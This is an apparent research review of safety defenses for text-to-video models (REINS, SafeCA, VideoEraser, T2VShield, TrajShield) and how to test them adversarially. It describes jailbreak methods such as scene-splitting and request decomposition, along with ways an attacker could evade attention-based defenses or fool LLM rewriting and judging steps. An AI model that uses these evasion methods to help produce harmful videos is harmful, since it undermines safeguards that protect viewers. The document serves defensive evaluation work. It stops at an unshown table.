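REINS made every model safer, but on average more than half of the SafeWatch-Bench videos were still unsafe. Kundu and colleagues describe video quality as preserved, which is reasonable for most of the text-to-video models. On the three image-to-video models, however, the steered version won only 12% to 20% of the scorer's comparisons.

SAFREE, a training-free safety method, had already worked on the video model CogVideoX-5B in 2024. The REINS paper still calls REINS the first training-free safety method for video diffusion, and it does not compare REINS with SAFREE.

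The same kind of classifier labels the videos used to find the steering direction and judges the final results, so the steering might partly exploit the classifier's mistakes. Ho and Salimans raised the same concern about classifier guidance. To check this, Kundu and colleagues used a second classifier trained on the other dataset, and the steered videos again moved to the safe side. This is useful evidence, although the two classifiers share a design and no people judged the videos.

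### What supports the "attack-robust" mark

Kundu and colleagues mark REINS as "Attack-robust" in their comparison of safety methods, and support this with a single experiment on one model, Wan2.1-1.3B. They ran the first 500 prompts from the public MMA-Diffusion collection with and without REINS, using the same starting noise, and kept the direction they had found with SafeSora prompts. Their own classifier labeled 42% of the videos safe without a defense and 79% with REINS.

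The MMA-Diffusion prompts are a static attack set made for Stable Diffusion, which has a different text encoder from Wan. The result shows that a direction learned from ordinary prompts also works on some oddly worded ones. But REINS produced a larger share of safe videos on these prompts (79%) than on ordinary SafeSora prompts (72%), and an attack aimed at REINS should have lowered that share. The MMA-Diffusion prompts are mainly sexual, and REINS may handle that category better than SafeSora's wider mix of harms.

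REINS acts on hidden activations, which depend on the prompt. Kundu and colleagues argue that filters fail because attackers can change a prompt's wording, whereas the attack doesn't control these activations. But an attacker could search, with REINS switched on, for wording that changes the activations in a way that gets past it.

The contrast with filters is also weaker than they suggest. Under the attack, the safety rate of LlamaPromptGuard-2, a prompt filter from Meta, fell from 67% to 61%, which they describe as a collapse. The undefended rate fell further, from 52% to 42%, so the filter prevented slightly more unsafe videos on the attack prompts than on the ordinary ones.

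### How SafeCA weakens unusual words

*SafeCA* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) works on cross-attention, through which the prompt affects the video. The paper compares 128 jailbreak prompts with 128 harmless ones in 28 cross-attention blocks at 20 denoising steps. The two groups became easier to tell apart as sampling went on, especially in the deeper blocks. Liang and colleagues infer that a small early deviation builds up and that a defense should therefore act early.

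Before deployment, SafeCA runs harmless prompts through the model to measure normal attention. For each selected block and step, it stores the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the attention features, the main directions in which the features vary, and a threshold $\tau$. About 85% of harmless examples fall below this threshold. SafeCA monitors 16 blocks during the first 60 steps.

When a user submits a prompt, SafeCA compares each word's attention $a$ with these records and calculates three factors:

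$$G_1=e^{-\gamma\max(0,\,z-\tau)},\qquad z=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

$$G_2=\frac{\text{clip}(a,\ \mu-k\sigma,\ \mu+k\sigma)}{a}$$

$$G_3=1-\eta\;\text{sigmoid}(d-\tau)$$

The first factor reduces attention that exceeds the threshold. The second pulls attention back into a band around the harmless average. The third applies a small correction when the overall pattern lies at a distance $d$ from the directions in which harmless prompts vary. SafeCA multiplies the three factors, keeps the product between 0.001 and 1, and scales the word's key and value by the result. A smaller product reduces the word's contribution to the video.

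The published settings are $\gamma=0.7$, $k=0.2$ and $\eta=0.05$. Suppose harmless attention has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A word with attention 0.20 is 5 standard deviations above the mean, so $G_1=e^{-2.45}\approx0.09$ and $G_2=0.104/0.20=0.52$, which together reduce the word to about 4% of its original strength. A word with attention 0.13 is at the threshold, so $G_1$ has no effect, but $G_2$ reduces its strength by a fifth.

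The band in $G_2$ is very narrow. If attention on harmless prompts followed a normal distribution, 42% of the values would lie above the band, and SafeCA would weaken those words too. This fits the results on harmless videos, whose structural similarity to the undefended versions was only 0.34 (1 means identical), although their meaning changed little.

Liang and colleagues also measured what each factor added. On T2VSafetyBench prompts, the attack success rate fell from 54.29% without a defense to 34.72% with the first factor, 27.81% with the first two and 23.93% with all three. They credit the third factor with making harmless videos more faithful. It slightly raised structural similarity but worsened the distance in meaning from 0.022 to 0.032.

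### Five kinds of jailbreak

*SafeCA* assumes an attacker who can use only the text interface and has no access to the weights or internal activations. Liang and colleagues used 280 prompts from T2VSafetyBench and four other sets of jailbreak prompts, from SneakyPrompt, DACA, AutoDAN and T2V-OptJail. SneakyPrompt and DACA were built for image models, and DACA breaks a forbidden request into innocent-looking descriptions. AutoDAN was built for language models, and T2V-OptJail searches for prompts that work on video models. The table gives the share of prompts that produced a harmful video.

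| Jailbreak | No defense | SafeCA | SafeCA, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2VSafetyBench prompts | 54.29% | 23.93% | 21.06% |
| SneakyPrompt | 57.14% | 18.33% | 16.13% |
| AutoDAN | 61.07% | 20.46% | 18.99% |
| DACA | 25.56% | 9.51% | 8.37% |
| T2V-OptJail | 59.29% | 24.33% | 21.41% |

SafeCA more than halved the success rate in every row, and human verdicts were similar to the automatic judge's. This evidence is broader than that for REINS, which used a single prompt set. But the attacks were not especially strong on these models. AutoDAN, the most successful, beat the benchmark's own prompts by less than seven percentage points, and DACA did much worse than those prompts.

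Liang and colleagues don't describe running any of the searches with SafeCA switched on. Their threat model would have allowed it, because someone with only a text interface can submit a prompt, watch the video and revise the prompt. An attacker could also rebuild SafeCA on a public model such as Open-Sora, since SafeCA reached its full effect with records from about 64 harmless prompts.

An attacker adapting to SafeCA would look for harmful prompts with ordinary attention patterns. SafeCA relies on dangerous prompts being unusual, as the jailbreaks in the test were. The visual synonyms from the *AEGIS* study may be less unusual because they use everyday words.

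SafeCA can't directly change the attention in closed commercial models, so it uses the attention in an open model to find suspicious words and rewrites the prompt without them. Liang and colleagues show one example on OpenAI's Sora but give no success rates for commercial models.

### VideoEraser and T2VShield

*SafeCA* compares its method with two earlier video defenses besides SAFREE. *VideoEraser* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines safety guidance with a projection of the text embedding that resembles SAFREE's. After removing the unwanted component from a flagged word, VideoEraser projects the word onto the average embedding of the whole prompt, so every flagged word becomes a multiple of that average. The average may still contain some of the unwanted concept.

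The guidance subtracts a multiple $\mu$ of the unwanted concept's direction at each step, averaged over frames to keep the video smooth:

$$\mu=\frac{t}{T}\cdot\frac{w_0}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\big|\epsilon_p^f-\epsilon_e^f\big|$$

Here $\epsilon_p^f$ and $\epsilon_e^f$ are the noise predictions for frame $f$ with the user's prompt and with the unwanted concept, and $F$ is the number of frames. The factor $t/T$ makes the guidance stronger as sampling goes on. Xu and colleagues write that the guidance cannot disappear when the two predictions are nearly equal. But in the formula, $\mu$ approaches zero in that case, so the safety term fades when the prompt matches the unwanted concept most closely. A large $w_0$ would limit the problem to very close matches, as SLD's large scale does.

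VideoEraser still worked well against prompts from existing attacks on image models. On AnimateDiff, it reduced the success rate of MMA-Diffusion prompts from 65.5% to 21.2% and that of UnlearnDiffAtk prompts from 55.6% to 10.6%. The UnlearnDiffAtk percentages are consistent with 142 prompts, as are Yoon and colleagues' percentages for SAFREE, so both teams probably reused the same published list. Most of the protection came from the guidance. On one version of the Ring-A-Bell prompts, success fell from 92.6% to 61.1% with the projection alone, 35.8% with the guidance alone and 26.3% with both. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated methods might get around VideoEraser.

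*T2VShield* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) protects a video model without modifying it. Before generation, a model that handles text and images interprets each prompt, identifies the risky parts and rewrites them, guided by similar examples retrieved from a collection of 143 harmless and 717 harmful videos with descriptions. After generation, detectors check the whole video, clips of about 15 frames and clips of about five. A single flagged clip is enough to block the video. On Open-Sora, T2VShield reduced the success rate of 280 T2VSafetyBench prompts from 52.9% to 17.2%.

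*SafeCA* gives the following results for all of these defenses. The SafeWatch column covers 300 prompts, and the last column shows the structural similarity between harmless videos generated with and without each defense.

| Defense | Attack success, T2VSafetyBench | Attack success, SafeWatch | Similarity of harmless videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.29% | 28.33% | 1.00 |
| Keyword filter | 45.36% | 19.33% | 1.00 |
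| VideoEraser | 43.25% | 15.33% | 0.11 |
| SAFREE | 39.64% | 16.67% | 0.19 |
| T2VShield | 29.73% | 14.96% | 0.38 |
| SafeCA | 23.93% | 13.33% | 0.34 |

SafeCA had the lowest attack success rate on both sets. But with 280 prompts, its lead of about six points over T2VShield on T2VSafetyBench could be due to chance, and the differences on SafeWatch are even smaller.

Results for the older defenses also vary widely between papers. In *T2VShield*, SAFREE reduced attack success on CogVideoX only from 55.6% to 55.3%, while in *SafeCA* it reduced attack success on CogVideo from 62.14% to 36.51%. T2VShield's attack success rate on Open-Sora was 17.2% in its own paper and 29.53% in *SafeCA*, although the undefended rates were almost the same. The two papers have the same first author, so unfamiliarity with T2VShield probably doesn't explain the difference. They may have used different settings, prompts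 or model versions. The difference between the two T2VShield results is larger than SafeCA's lead.

### TrajShield and risks that develop over time

A prompt can be harmless as written and still lead to a harmful video. *TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two men in a heated argument. An image would show the argument, but a video model has to generate what happens next and may show a fight. The paper calls this *temporally emergent risk*.

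TrajShield uses a language model to predict the beginning, middle and end of the scene before any video is generated. It scores each stage for harmful content, dangerous change from the previous stage, and where the action is heading. If any score is too high, TrajShield finds the earliest risky stage and rewrites the action from there, keeping the characters and setting.

Zou and colleagues tested this on six commercial models with 50 plain unsafe prompts in each of 14 categories. On Sora 2, the attack success rate fell from 90.71% to 20.86%, and on Google's Veo 3.1 from 70.29% to 16.00%. The results were less consistent for harms that depend on time. In the category "dynamic variation", the rate fell from 98% to 22% on Sora 2 but stayed at 20% on Kling 2.1.

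TrajShield was also tested on prompts from four existing attacks. Two of these, SceneSplit and SPARK, exploit the structure of video. SceneSplit divides a harmful story into scenes that each look innocent. Without a defense, SceneSplit and SPARK succeeded 93.29% and 95.14% of the time, respectively, on Sora 2. With TrajShield, success rates were between about 6% and 21% for all the attacks and models.

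### How the five defenses were tested

| Defense | Attacks used | Attacker access | Attack optimized against the defense? | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINS | 500 public MMA-Diffusion prompts | Fixed prompts only | No | The designers' own classifier |
| SafeCA | T2VSafetyBench, SneakyPrompt, AutoDAN, DACA, T2V-OptJail | Text interface only | None reported | GPT-4o and people |
| T2VShield | T2VSafetyBench and SafeWatch prompts | Text interface; may revise prompts after seeing videos | None reported | GPT-4o and people |
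| VideoEraser | Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion, Prompting4Debugging, UnlearnDiffAtk | Prompts from attacks on image models | None reported | Automatic detection of the concept |
| TrajShield | T2VSafetyBench, Ring-A-Bell, DACA, SceneSplit, SPARK | Text prompts to commercial models | None reported | GPT-4o and three annotators |

T2VShield has the clearest gap between its threat model and its experiments. The threat model allows an attacker to revise prompts repeatedly, but the experiments used a fixed sample from each benchmark.

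T2VShield and TrajShield both rely on a language model to interpret and rewrite the prompt, so the persuasive attacks that Nasr and colleagues used could work on the rewriting step. A tester would have to find a prompt that is still harmful after the language model rewrites it and that the video model then follows.

The models used to judge whether attacks succeed also need checking. In one of the simpler defenses tested in *T2VShield*, GPT-4o examined each finished video and blocked the unsafe ones. GPT-4o also judged which attacks had succeeded. If it had applied the same standard both times, the filter should have stopped nearly every successful attack, but the success rate on CogVideoX fell only from 55.6% to 47.2%. *T2VShield* doesn't explain the discrepancy. The filter and the judge may have had different instructions, or GPT-4o may have given inconsistent verdicts on the same video.

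Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *CleanVideo* that their method erases concepts from three video models, even under attacks meant to recover them, "when the protected pipeline remains intact". That condition suits a hosted service but not a model that someone runs at home.

### What video changes for an attacker

An attacker needs only a few harmful frames, and a judge may miss them. T2VShield's threat model counts an attack as successful if at least one frame is harmful, but its GPT-4o judge received only one frame per second. The REINS classifier examines eight frames, or about one in eight for a 57-frame LTX-Video clip, so a harmful moment lasting three frames would fall between the samples more than half the time. A defense can therefore appear to succeed when it has only shortened the harmful content.

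A video can also be harmful because of its motion or the order of events, even if no single frame is objectionable. Zou and colleagues therefore define a video as unsafe if any continuous stretch of frames is harmful. An 81-frame clip contains 3,321 continuous stretches, counting single frames, and a judge that evaluates each frame separately can't properly assess the longer ones.

The defenses are poorly suited to harm that unfolds over time. REINS averages activations over all frames before computing its steering direction, then adds the same vector to every frame. It can respond to the order of events only if that order affects the average. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that SafeCA may not cover prompts whose meaning unfolds over a long stretch of video. TrajShield addresses the problem directly, but with only three stages, which its designers call coarse.

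Gradient attacks take much more computation on video models than on image models. The latent for an 81-frame Wan clip has 302,400 positions, about 74 times as many as the 4,096 in a standard Stable Diffusion image. An attack that backpropagates through the whole sampling process must compute gradients for all these positions at every step. If its objective depends on the finished video, it must also backpropagate through the decoder.

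Attackers can use less compute with the step-by-step objective of Prompting4Debugging, which avoids the full denoising chain and isn't specific to images. They can also search for prompts on low-resolution videos. *T2VShield* reports that attack success on an undefended model stayed between 52.4% and 53.1% at resolutions from 144 to 480 lines, and notes that fast low-resolution generation would let an attacker refine prompts with much less compute.

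Image-to-video models give the attacker a second input, the source image, which *AdvI2I* exploited in image editing. Kundu and colleagues tested REINS on three of these models, but only with unaltered inputs.

### What optimization can do to a video model

*T2VAttack* (Li, Min and colleagues, December 2025) shows that a short search can strongly affect what a video model produces. The attacker changes a word or two of an ordinary prompt to make the video stop matching the request or lose its motion, not to jailbreak the model. The attacker sees only the finished videos and scores each one automatically, by its match to the original prompt or by the amount of movement.

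One version of the attack replaces important words in the prompt with synonyms, and the other adds a word. Adding one word, chosen after 64 trial videos, lowered Open-Sora's score for matching the prompt from 80.1 to 50.0 and its motion score from 67.9 to 5.5. Synonyms lowered CogVideoX's matching score from 79.8 to 52.7. On ModelScope, the matching score fell by 11.9 points with eight trial videos and by 25.1 points with 64.

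HunyuanVideo, the largest model, was more robust. Adding a word reduced its motion score from 72.1 to 42.2. Li and colleagues attribute this robustness to the model's built-in prompt rewriting, which neutralizes the added word. This is some evidence that rewriting can disrupt an attack, though the search was not designed to get around rewriting.

They also adapted an existing attack on image models that targets only the text encoder. It moved the prompt's embedding considerably but lowered the matching score by at most 3.3 points on any of the four video models. The distance the embedding moved was almost uncorrelated with how much the video changed. A defense tested only against such attacks could therefore look robust because the attacks have little effect on the video even without the defense.

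*T2VAttack* shows that black-box optimization on video models is feasible with a few dozen attempts, provided that the search scores the finished video. Its results don't predict how often a similar search would defeat REINS or SafeCA, because there are many more ways to spoil a video than to produce a particular kind of harmful one. To attack a safety method, the search would have to score harmfulness and run with the defense on.

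## What a credible test of a video safety method must contain

Researchers have tested the recent video defenses on existing attack prompts, but apparently nobody has published a search for attacks aimed at any of these defenses. Someone who wants to run one can borrow from the work on image classifiers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) made a checklist from the mistakes that had made weak classifier defenses look strong. They warn against following it mechanically, because a useless defense could pass every item and some of the strongest defenses they knew of failed at least one.

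A computer can count how often an attack makes a classifier give the wrong label, but someone has to judge whether an attack on a video generator produced a harmful video. Each attempt on a video generator also takes minutes of computing time, compared with a fraction of a second for a classifier.

### Why a benchmark is not enough

SafeCA, T2VShield and TrajShield all took test prompts from *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which contains 4,400 prompts covering 12 kinds of harm, including pornography, gore, misinformation and copyright infringement. Of these prompts, 2,325 were selected from real users' requests to video models, GPT-4 wrote 1,230, and the other 845 came from three attacks on image models. One category, temporal risk, covers videos whose frames are harmless individually but harmful in sequence, such as a billboard that shows the two halves of an obscenity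 in turn.

This attack set is static, with the usual limits, and some of its prompts work poorly on certain models. Two of the three attacks fill prompts with gibberish, and Miao and colleagues found the attacks less effective on the open model Open-Sora, which couldn't interpret the gibberish. A defense tested on Open-Sora with those prompts would get credit for attacks that failed for this reason.

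A video model can look safe because it is too weak to produce the unsafe content. Human reviewers judged 90.6% of the temporal-risk videos from the commercial model Pika unsafe, but only 3% to 4% of those from three other models. Miao and colleagues attribute this to Pika being better at complex motion and at turning one thing into another, which these prompts require. Every test of a defense must therefore also report the undefended model's result on the same prompts and with the same starting noise.

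Testers should also check whether the videos still show what the prompt asked for, because a defense that makes the model produce only a blur keeps the videos safe but leaves the model useless. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), whose 392 test cases each pair a text prompt with an opening frame, measures both safety and how well the video matches the prompt.

### Stating who the attacker is

Carlini and colleagues want every defense to come with a threat model that states the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, because without one there may be no experiment that could prove the claim wrong. Kundu and colleagues call REINS "attack-robust", a label that has this problem because it doesn't specify which attacks or how many attempts.

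The threat model for a video defense should list the harms the defense is meant to prevent. It should also specify whether the attacker has the weights or sees only finished videos, can revise a prompt after a failure, can upload an image, and can choose the starting noise. It should include the number of attempts allowed, which matters as much as any of these.

Designers should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to keep a small secret if its owner can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each video meets these conditions, but a fixed steering direction doesn't, because anyone with the same public model can estimate a similar one. A hidden list of blocked concepts also fails, as it did in Stable Diffusion's image checker.

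### Searching against the whole system

The attack has to run against everything a user's request passes through, including any prompt filter, rewriting step and output classifier. A prompt that gets past a steering method may still fail at the filter, so testers have to search with both in place to find prompts that pass both. They should then repeat the attack on each part alone, so that a strong prompt filter doesn't hide a weak steering method.

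Testers should also search for attack prompts with the safeguard switched off, then try those prompts with it on. Against Safe Latent Diffusion, this worked better than searching with the safeguard on. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same check for classifiers. If the prompts found with the safeguard off work better, the search with the safeguard on needs to be fixed.

Some video defenses are hard to attack with gradient methods. Latent Variable Defense counts yes-or-no votes, and SafeCA clips attention values to a fixed band, so small changes to the input may not affect the result. Testers should replace these operations with smooth approximations while searching for an attack, but use the real operations when measuring the attack's success.

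*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests several controls for telling a strong defense from a broken attack, and they carry over well to video:

- Run the same search on the undefended model. If it fails there too, its failure on the defended model means nothing.
- Weaken the defense gradually. For REINS, the tester can lower the steering strength $\lambda$ towards zero, and the attack success rate should rise to the undefended level.
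- Fix the starting noise. An attack that can't succeed even for one known noise sample is probably not working, and averaging over many samples won't help it.

The test should report results for soft prompts and hard prompts separately. If only soft prompts succeed, the designers should say that nobody has yet found text that makes the model generate the blocked content.

Image-to-video models remove much of this distinction. Any user can upload an image, and pixel values are nearly continuous, so an attacker can upload the result of a gradient search with little rounding. A test of a safety method for these models must include attacks on the uploaded image as well as the text.

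### How many attempts

Video papers often generate one video per prompt. Suppose a harmful request gets past a defense 2% of the time, and the outcome of each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{50}\approx 0.64$$

If every request were equally hard to block, a defense that stops 98% of attempts would fail about two times out of three against a user who tries 50 times. In practice, some requests get through more easily than others. If half of them succeed on 4% of attempts and the rest never do, the average is still 2% per attempt, but only about 44% of requests succeed within 50 attempts. Testers therefore need to run each prompt with many seeds (the numbers that determine the starting noise).

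Finding no successes at all is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent trials is $(1-p)^{100}$. This stays above 5% until $p$ reaches

$$1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03$$

If a safety method blocks all 100 attacks in a test, its true failure rate could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker with 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once 78% of the time. If the 100 trials are really 20 prompts with five seeds each, and the prompt alone decides the outcome, the test has only 20 independent results and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 14%. Lowering that limit to 0.3% takes about 1,000 independent trials with no failures.

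Even 1,000 trials measure a method's resistance only to attacks like the ones tested. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker who looks for it might find it quickly.

Repeated attempts can also make a search look better than it is. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, resubmitting the original prompt 20 times would succeed on 33% of requests. The test therefore needs a baseline that gives the original prompt as many attempts as the search. Testers should also rerun each successful attack prompt with new seeds, since some will have succeeded by luck.

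### Increasing the effort until success levels off

A single success rate at a fixed number of attempts doesn't show whether more attempts would have raised it much. *TempQ-Jail* (2026), a study of attacks on video models with a limited number of queries, measures the share of cases in which the attack succeeds within the first $B$ queries, and averages this over every $B$ up to a maximum. The full curve of success rate against $B$ is more informative than the average. If the rate is 10% after 10 queries, 20% after 20 and 38% after 40, it was still rising quickly when the test ended, so the test stopped too early.

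Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of search steps and checking that the attack's success doesn't increase. They point out that hardly any realistic attacker can run 100 steps of gradient search but not 1,000. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that a defense doesn't offer real security if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can overcome it in 24 hours.

A flat curve may only mean that this particular search has run out of ideas, so the test should include attacks that work differently, such as a gradient search, a search in which a language model rewrites the prompt, and people. Running several near-copies of one method adds little. The results should then be pooled for each harmful goal. If $s(a,x)$ is 1 when attack $a$ succeeds on goal $x$ and 0 otherwise, and there are $N$ goals, then

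$$\frac1N\sum_x\max_a s(a,x)\ \ge\ \max_a\frac1N\sum_x s(a,x)$$

The pooled success rate is the share of goals that at least one attack achieves, and it can be higher than the success rate of the best single attack. Suppose one attack succeeds on 60 of 200 goals and another on 50, with 20 in common. The best attack has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 90 goals, or 45%. A test should report the total number of attempts alongside the pooled rate, since adding attacks also adds chances to succeed by luck.

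### Checking the judge

In *T2VSafetyBench*, Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and gave it one frame per second of video, the original prompt and a definition of the harm. A three-second clip from Pika has 72 frames, so GPT-4 saw about three of them and could easily miss a brief harmful moment. They considered this rate sufficient because the models of the time produced only gradual changes between frames. That reason weakens as models learn to generate faster action.

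Sixty volunteers also watched the full videos, with at least three judging each one. The table compares the shares of videos that GPT-4 and the volunteers judged unsafe.

| Model and kind of harm | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pika, disturbing content | 73.4% | 97.8% |
| Pika, temporal risk | 81.3% | 90.6% |
| Pika, pornography | 22.3% | 30.4% |
| Stable Video Diffusion, political sensitivity | 70.2% | 49.6% |
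| Pika, average of all 12 kinds | 53.4% | 59.0% |
| Open-Sora, average of all 12 kinds | 53.9% | 52.1% |

GPT-4's judgments and the volunteers' had a correlation above 0.8 for eight of the 12 kinds of harm, and Miao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is suitable for large evaluations. But correlation only measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A judge that scored every video 20 points lower than the volunteers did would still correlate perfectly with them. On average, GPT-4 rated Open-Sora the least safe of the four models, while the volunteers rated Pika the least safe by a clear margin.

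Something similar happened in a comparison of defenses. In *SafeCA*, Liang and colleagues report both automatic and human attack success rates for the video model CogVideo:

| Defense on CogVideo | Automatic judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.14% | 60.41% |
| SafeCA | 27.56% | 33.41% |
| VideoEraser | 31.14% | 29.11% |
| T2VShield | 34.29% | 39.17% |
| SAFREE | 36.51% | 32.16% |

The automatic judge ranks SafeCA first, but the human reviewers rank it third, behind VideoEraser and SAFREE. Liang and colleagues write that SafeCA keeps a consistent advantage in the human ratings, which isn't true on this model. The gaps between the top three in those ratings are small enough to be chance, so they don't show that VideoEraser is better either. Still, which defense ranks first can depend on the choice of judge.

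When the same judge scores the defended and undefended videos, its errors cancel out only if it makes the same errors on both. Suppose a judge catches 80% of harmful undefended videos and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 60% of the videos are harmful, the measured rate is 50%. Suppose a defense then cuts the true rate to 30% but also makes the remaining harmful moments shorter, so the judge catches only 40% of the harmful videos. The measured rate is now 15.5%, a reduction of more than two thirds, although the defense only halved the number of harmful videos.

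The way a judge combines frames can also hide harm. *Sparse Evidence, Decoupled Decisions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that take video as input and finds that averaging over frames dilutes the evidence from a single harmful one. If one frame out of eight scores 0.9 for harm and the others score 0.1, the average is 0.2, which is below a threshold of 0.5 even though the highest score is 0.9.

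Kundu and colleagues' classifier for REINS averages over frames in this way. It first lets information pass between the frames, which may reduce the problem, but they don't test it on videos with one brief harmful moment. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, taking the highest frame score caught 99% to 100% of three kinds of attack but wrongly rejected up to 30% of a small set of deliberately difficult harmless requests. This rule also can't recognize harm that comes only from motion or the order of events.

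An automated judge can agree well with people overall and still be too inaccurate to confirm a low attack success rate. In *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), a study of attacks that make image models draw harmful text, GPT-4o agreed with three human raters 92.5% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that allows for chance) of 0.85. If a judge is wrong on 7.5% of images, its errors alone could produce a reported attack success rate of 3%.

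A credible test should use a judge that is given continuous clips at close to the full frame rate and is not part of the defense. People should then watch a random sample of the judged videos without knowing which came from the defended model. The sample has to include videos that the judge called safe, because checking only the reported successes would reveal false alarms but not missed harm. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure the attacks had not merely exploited weaknesses in the scoring. Checking by hand is especially important when a search uses the judge's score as feedback, since the search will find the judge's mistakes as readily as the defense's.

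### Harmless requests

In the REINS experiments, Kundu and colleagues include a prompt filter for comparison and count each prompt it blocks as a safe video. This makes sense as a measure of harm, but a filter that blocked every prompt would score 100%, with an attack success rate of zero.

A credible test also needs harmless prompts, run at the same settings that produced the safety result. Many of them should ask for scenes that resemble the forbidden subjects without being harmful, such as a surgical training video, a stage fight or a beach scene, because a defense is most likely to go wrong on these. Liang and colleagues measured SafeCA's side effects on 100 harmless prompts written in the style of a general video collection, which are probably easier for a defense to handle.

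For defenses that block videos, Carlini and colleagues recommend a curve that shows how many harmful and harmless inputs the system rejects at each threshold. Readers can then compare two defenses at the same rate of false alarms. Methods that steer the video don't block anything, so testers have to ask people whether the video still shows what the prompt asked for. Measuring similarity to the video generated without the defense is less useful, since two good videos of the same scene can differ in almost every pixel.

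### Code and outside replication

Small implementation details can change a result, and papers often omit them or get them wrong. In *T2VShield*, Liang and colleagues compare the speed of several defenses on CogVideoX. Their table lists 54,500 seconds for a "training-free defense" on 100 samples, but the text gives the same number for an unlearning method. The attack success rate without a defense is 44.1% in this comparison and 55.6% elsewhere in the paper. These discrepancies may have a simple explanation, but a reader would need the code to find it.

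The code should include the complete defense, its settings and a simple command that runs it on a new prompt. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that when the ICLR 2018 defenses were re-tested, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. Access to code had improved by 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues got the source code of all thirteen defenses they attacked, either from public releases or by asking for it.

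Someone other than the designers should then repeat the attack. Carlini and colleagues say that designers who have spent months making a defense work must "completely switch their frame of mind" to try to break it, and few people can do that well with their own work. Outsiders rarely do it for them. In 2019, about ten papers proposed defenses against adversarial examples for every one that re-evaluated existing defenses.

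### What the search would cost

Computing time is the most common practical objection to such tests. *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* gives an average of 85.4 seconds to generate a video with MagicTime. A search with 200 harmful prompts and 20 queries for each produces 4,000 videos:

$$\frac{200\times20\times85.4\ \text{s}}{3600\ \text{s/h}}\approx 95\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

Newer models take longer. *Get the Next Moment Right* (2026) reports 303.7 seconds per video for MiniMax H3, and *SynthForensics* (2026) reports 14 minutes for the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, both on A100 GPUs. The table uses $3 per A100-hour, the going rate according to *BadVideo* (2025). MagicTime's time may come from a different GPU, so its cost is only a rough estimate.

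| Model | Time per video | 4,000 videos | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagicTime | 85.4 seconds | 95 GPU-hours | $285 |
| MiniMax H3 | 303.7 seconds | 337 GPU-hours | $1,010 |
| Wan2.1 14B | 14 minutes | 933 GPU-hours | $2,800 |

A fuller test might need three times as many videos. It would search for prompts once with the defense on and once with it off, then try the best prompt for each of the 200 goals on ten new seeds, both with and without the defense. That comes to 12,000 videos, which would cost about $850 for MagicTime and $8,400 for Wan2.1.

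Gradient searches take more time per video. *Get the Next Moment Right* includes a method that computes gradients during denoising to make videos more realistic. On the three models tested, the method took 2.2 to 2.9 times as long per video as ordinary text-to-video generation. An attack would have to repeat such calculations many times for each prompt, though the step-by-step objective of Prompting4Debugging would make each one require less computation.

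Kundu and colleagues say that others can reproduce the REINS results in under 24 GPU-hours per model. Adding the basic search would at least quadruple that, which would be a burden for a small university group with nine models to test. Such a group could reasonably attack one or two models thoroughly and run only the standard benchmarks on the others. The human checks take little time, since one person spending 20 seconds per clip can judge 500 clips in less than three hours.

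### Attackers who don't have the weights

Another objection is that white-box attackers are unrealistic, because a company that keeps its model private only has to worry about people who send prompts and watch the results. Such a company only needs to claim that its system resists a certain number of prompt-only attempts, and testers can check that without gradients.

White-box tests are still useful for the company's own evaluation. Its testers have the weights, and by using gradients they may find in an hour a weakness that outside users would take months to find by trial and error. A system that resists a good white-box attack should also resist attackers with less access, but resisting those attackers doesn't show that it would resist a white-box attack. If the service runs a public model, outside attackers can use gradients too.

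The test has to limit the attacker to a realistic number of attempts. A service may allow each account 50 videos a day, but an attacker can open several accounts, and people can share a prompt once it works. If the service relies on banning users after repeated refusals, the test should include the banning system.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can delete the safeguard, so its resistance to attack is irrelevant in that case. The safeguard can still protect users who don't want to see harmful material, and companies that host the model can still rely on it. Designers who test on open models should say that their results apply to these two uses.

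### Publishing attacks

Attack research may also help people who want to make harmful videos. Researchers who attacked image classifiers mostly didn't worry about this. Tramèr and colleagues released the code for all their attacks so that others could re-evaluate defenses. A list of prompts that produce violent or sexual videos on a public service is more dangerous than a mislabeled test picture, which harms nobody.

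How much an attack helps depends on the target. It adds little against an open model whose safeguard can be removed. If a defense exists only in a research paper, no one relies on it yet, so that is the best time to find out it doesn't work. For a service that is already running, researchers can tell the operator first, publish the success rates and the general method, and share the prompts only with other researchers. Miao and colleagues release the attack prompts in their benchmark only on request, for research purposes.

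Keeping the prompts secret makes replication harder, and no solution fully fixes this. An independent group with access to the prompts could confirm the result, but readers would have to trust that group. Published defenses can also give attackers useful information. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could reverse the REINS method to make a model's videos more harmful, and they withhold the unsafe videos they used to compute the steering direction.

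### Matching the claim to the test

Some defenses don't need the full test. A method that only makes accidental nudity less common is still useful, and its designers shouldn't have to spend months attacking it, but they should claim only that reduction. The table lists four claims and the minimum evidence needed to support each. Each row also requires everything in the rows above it.

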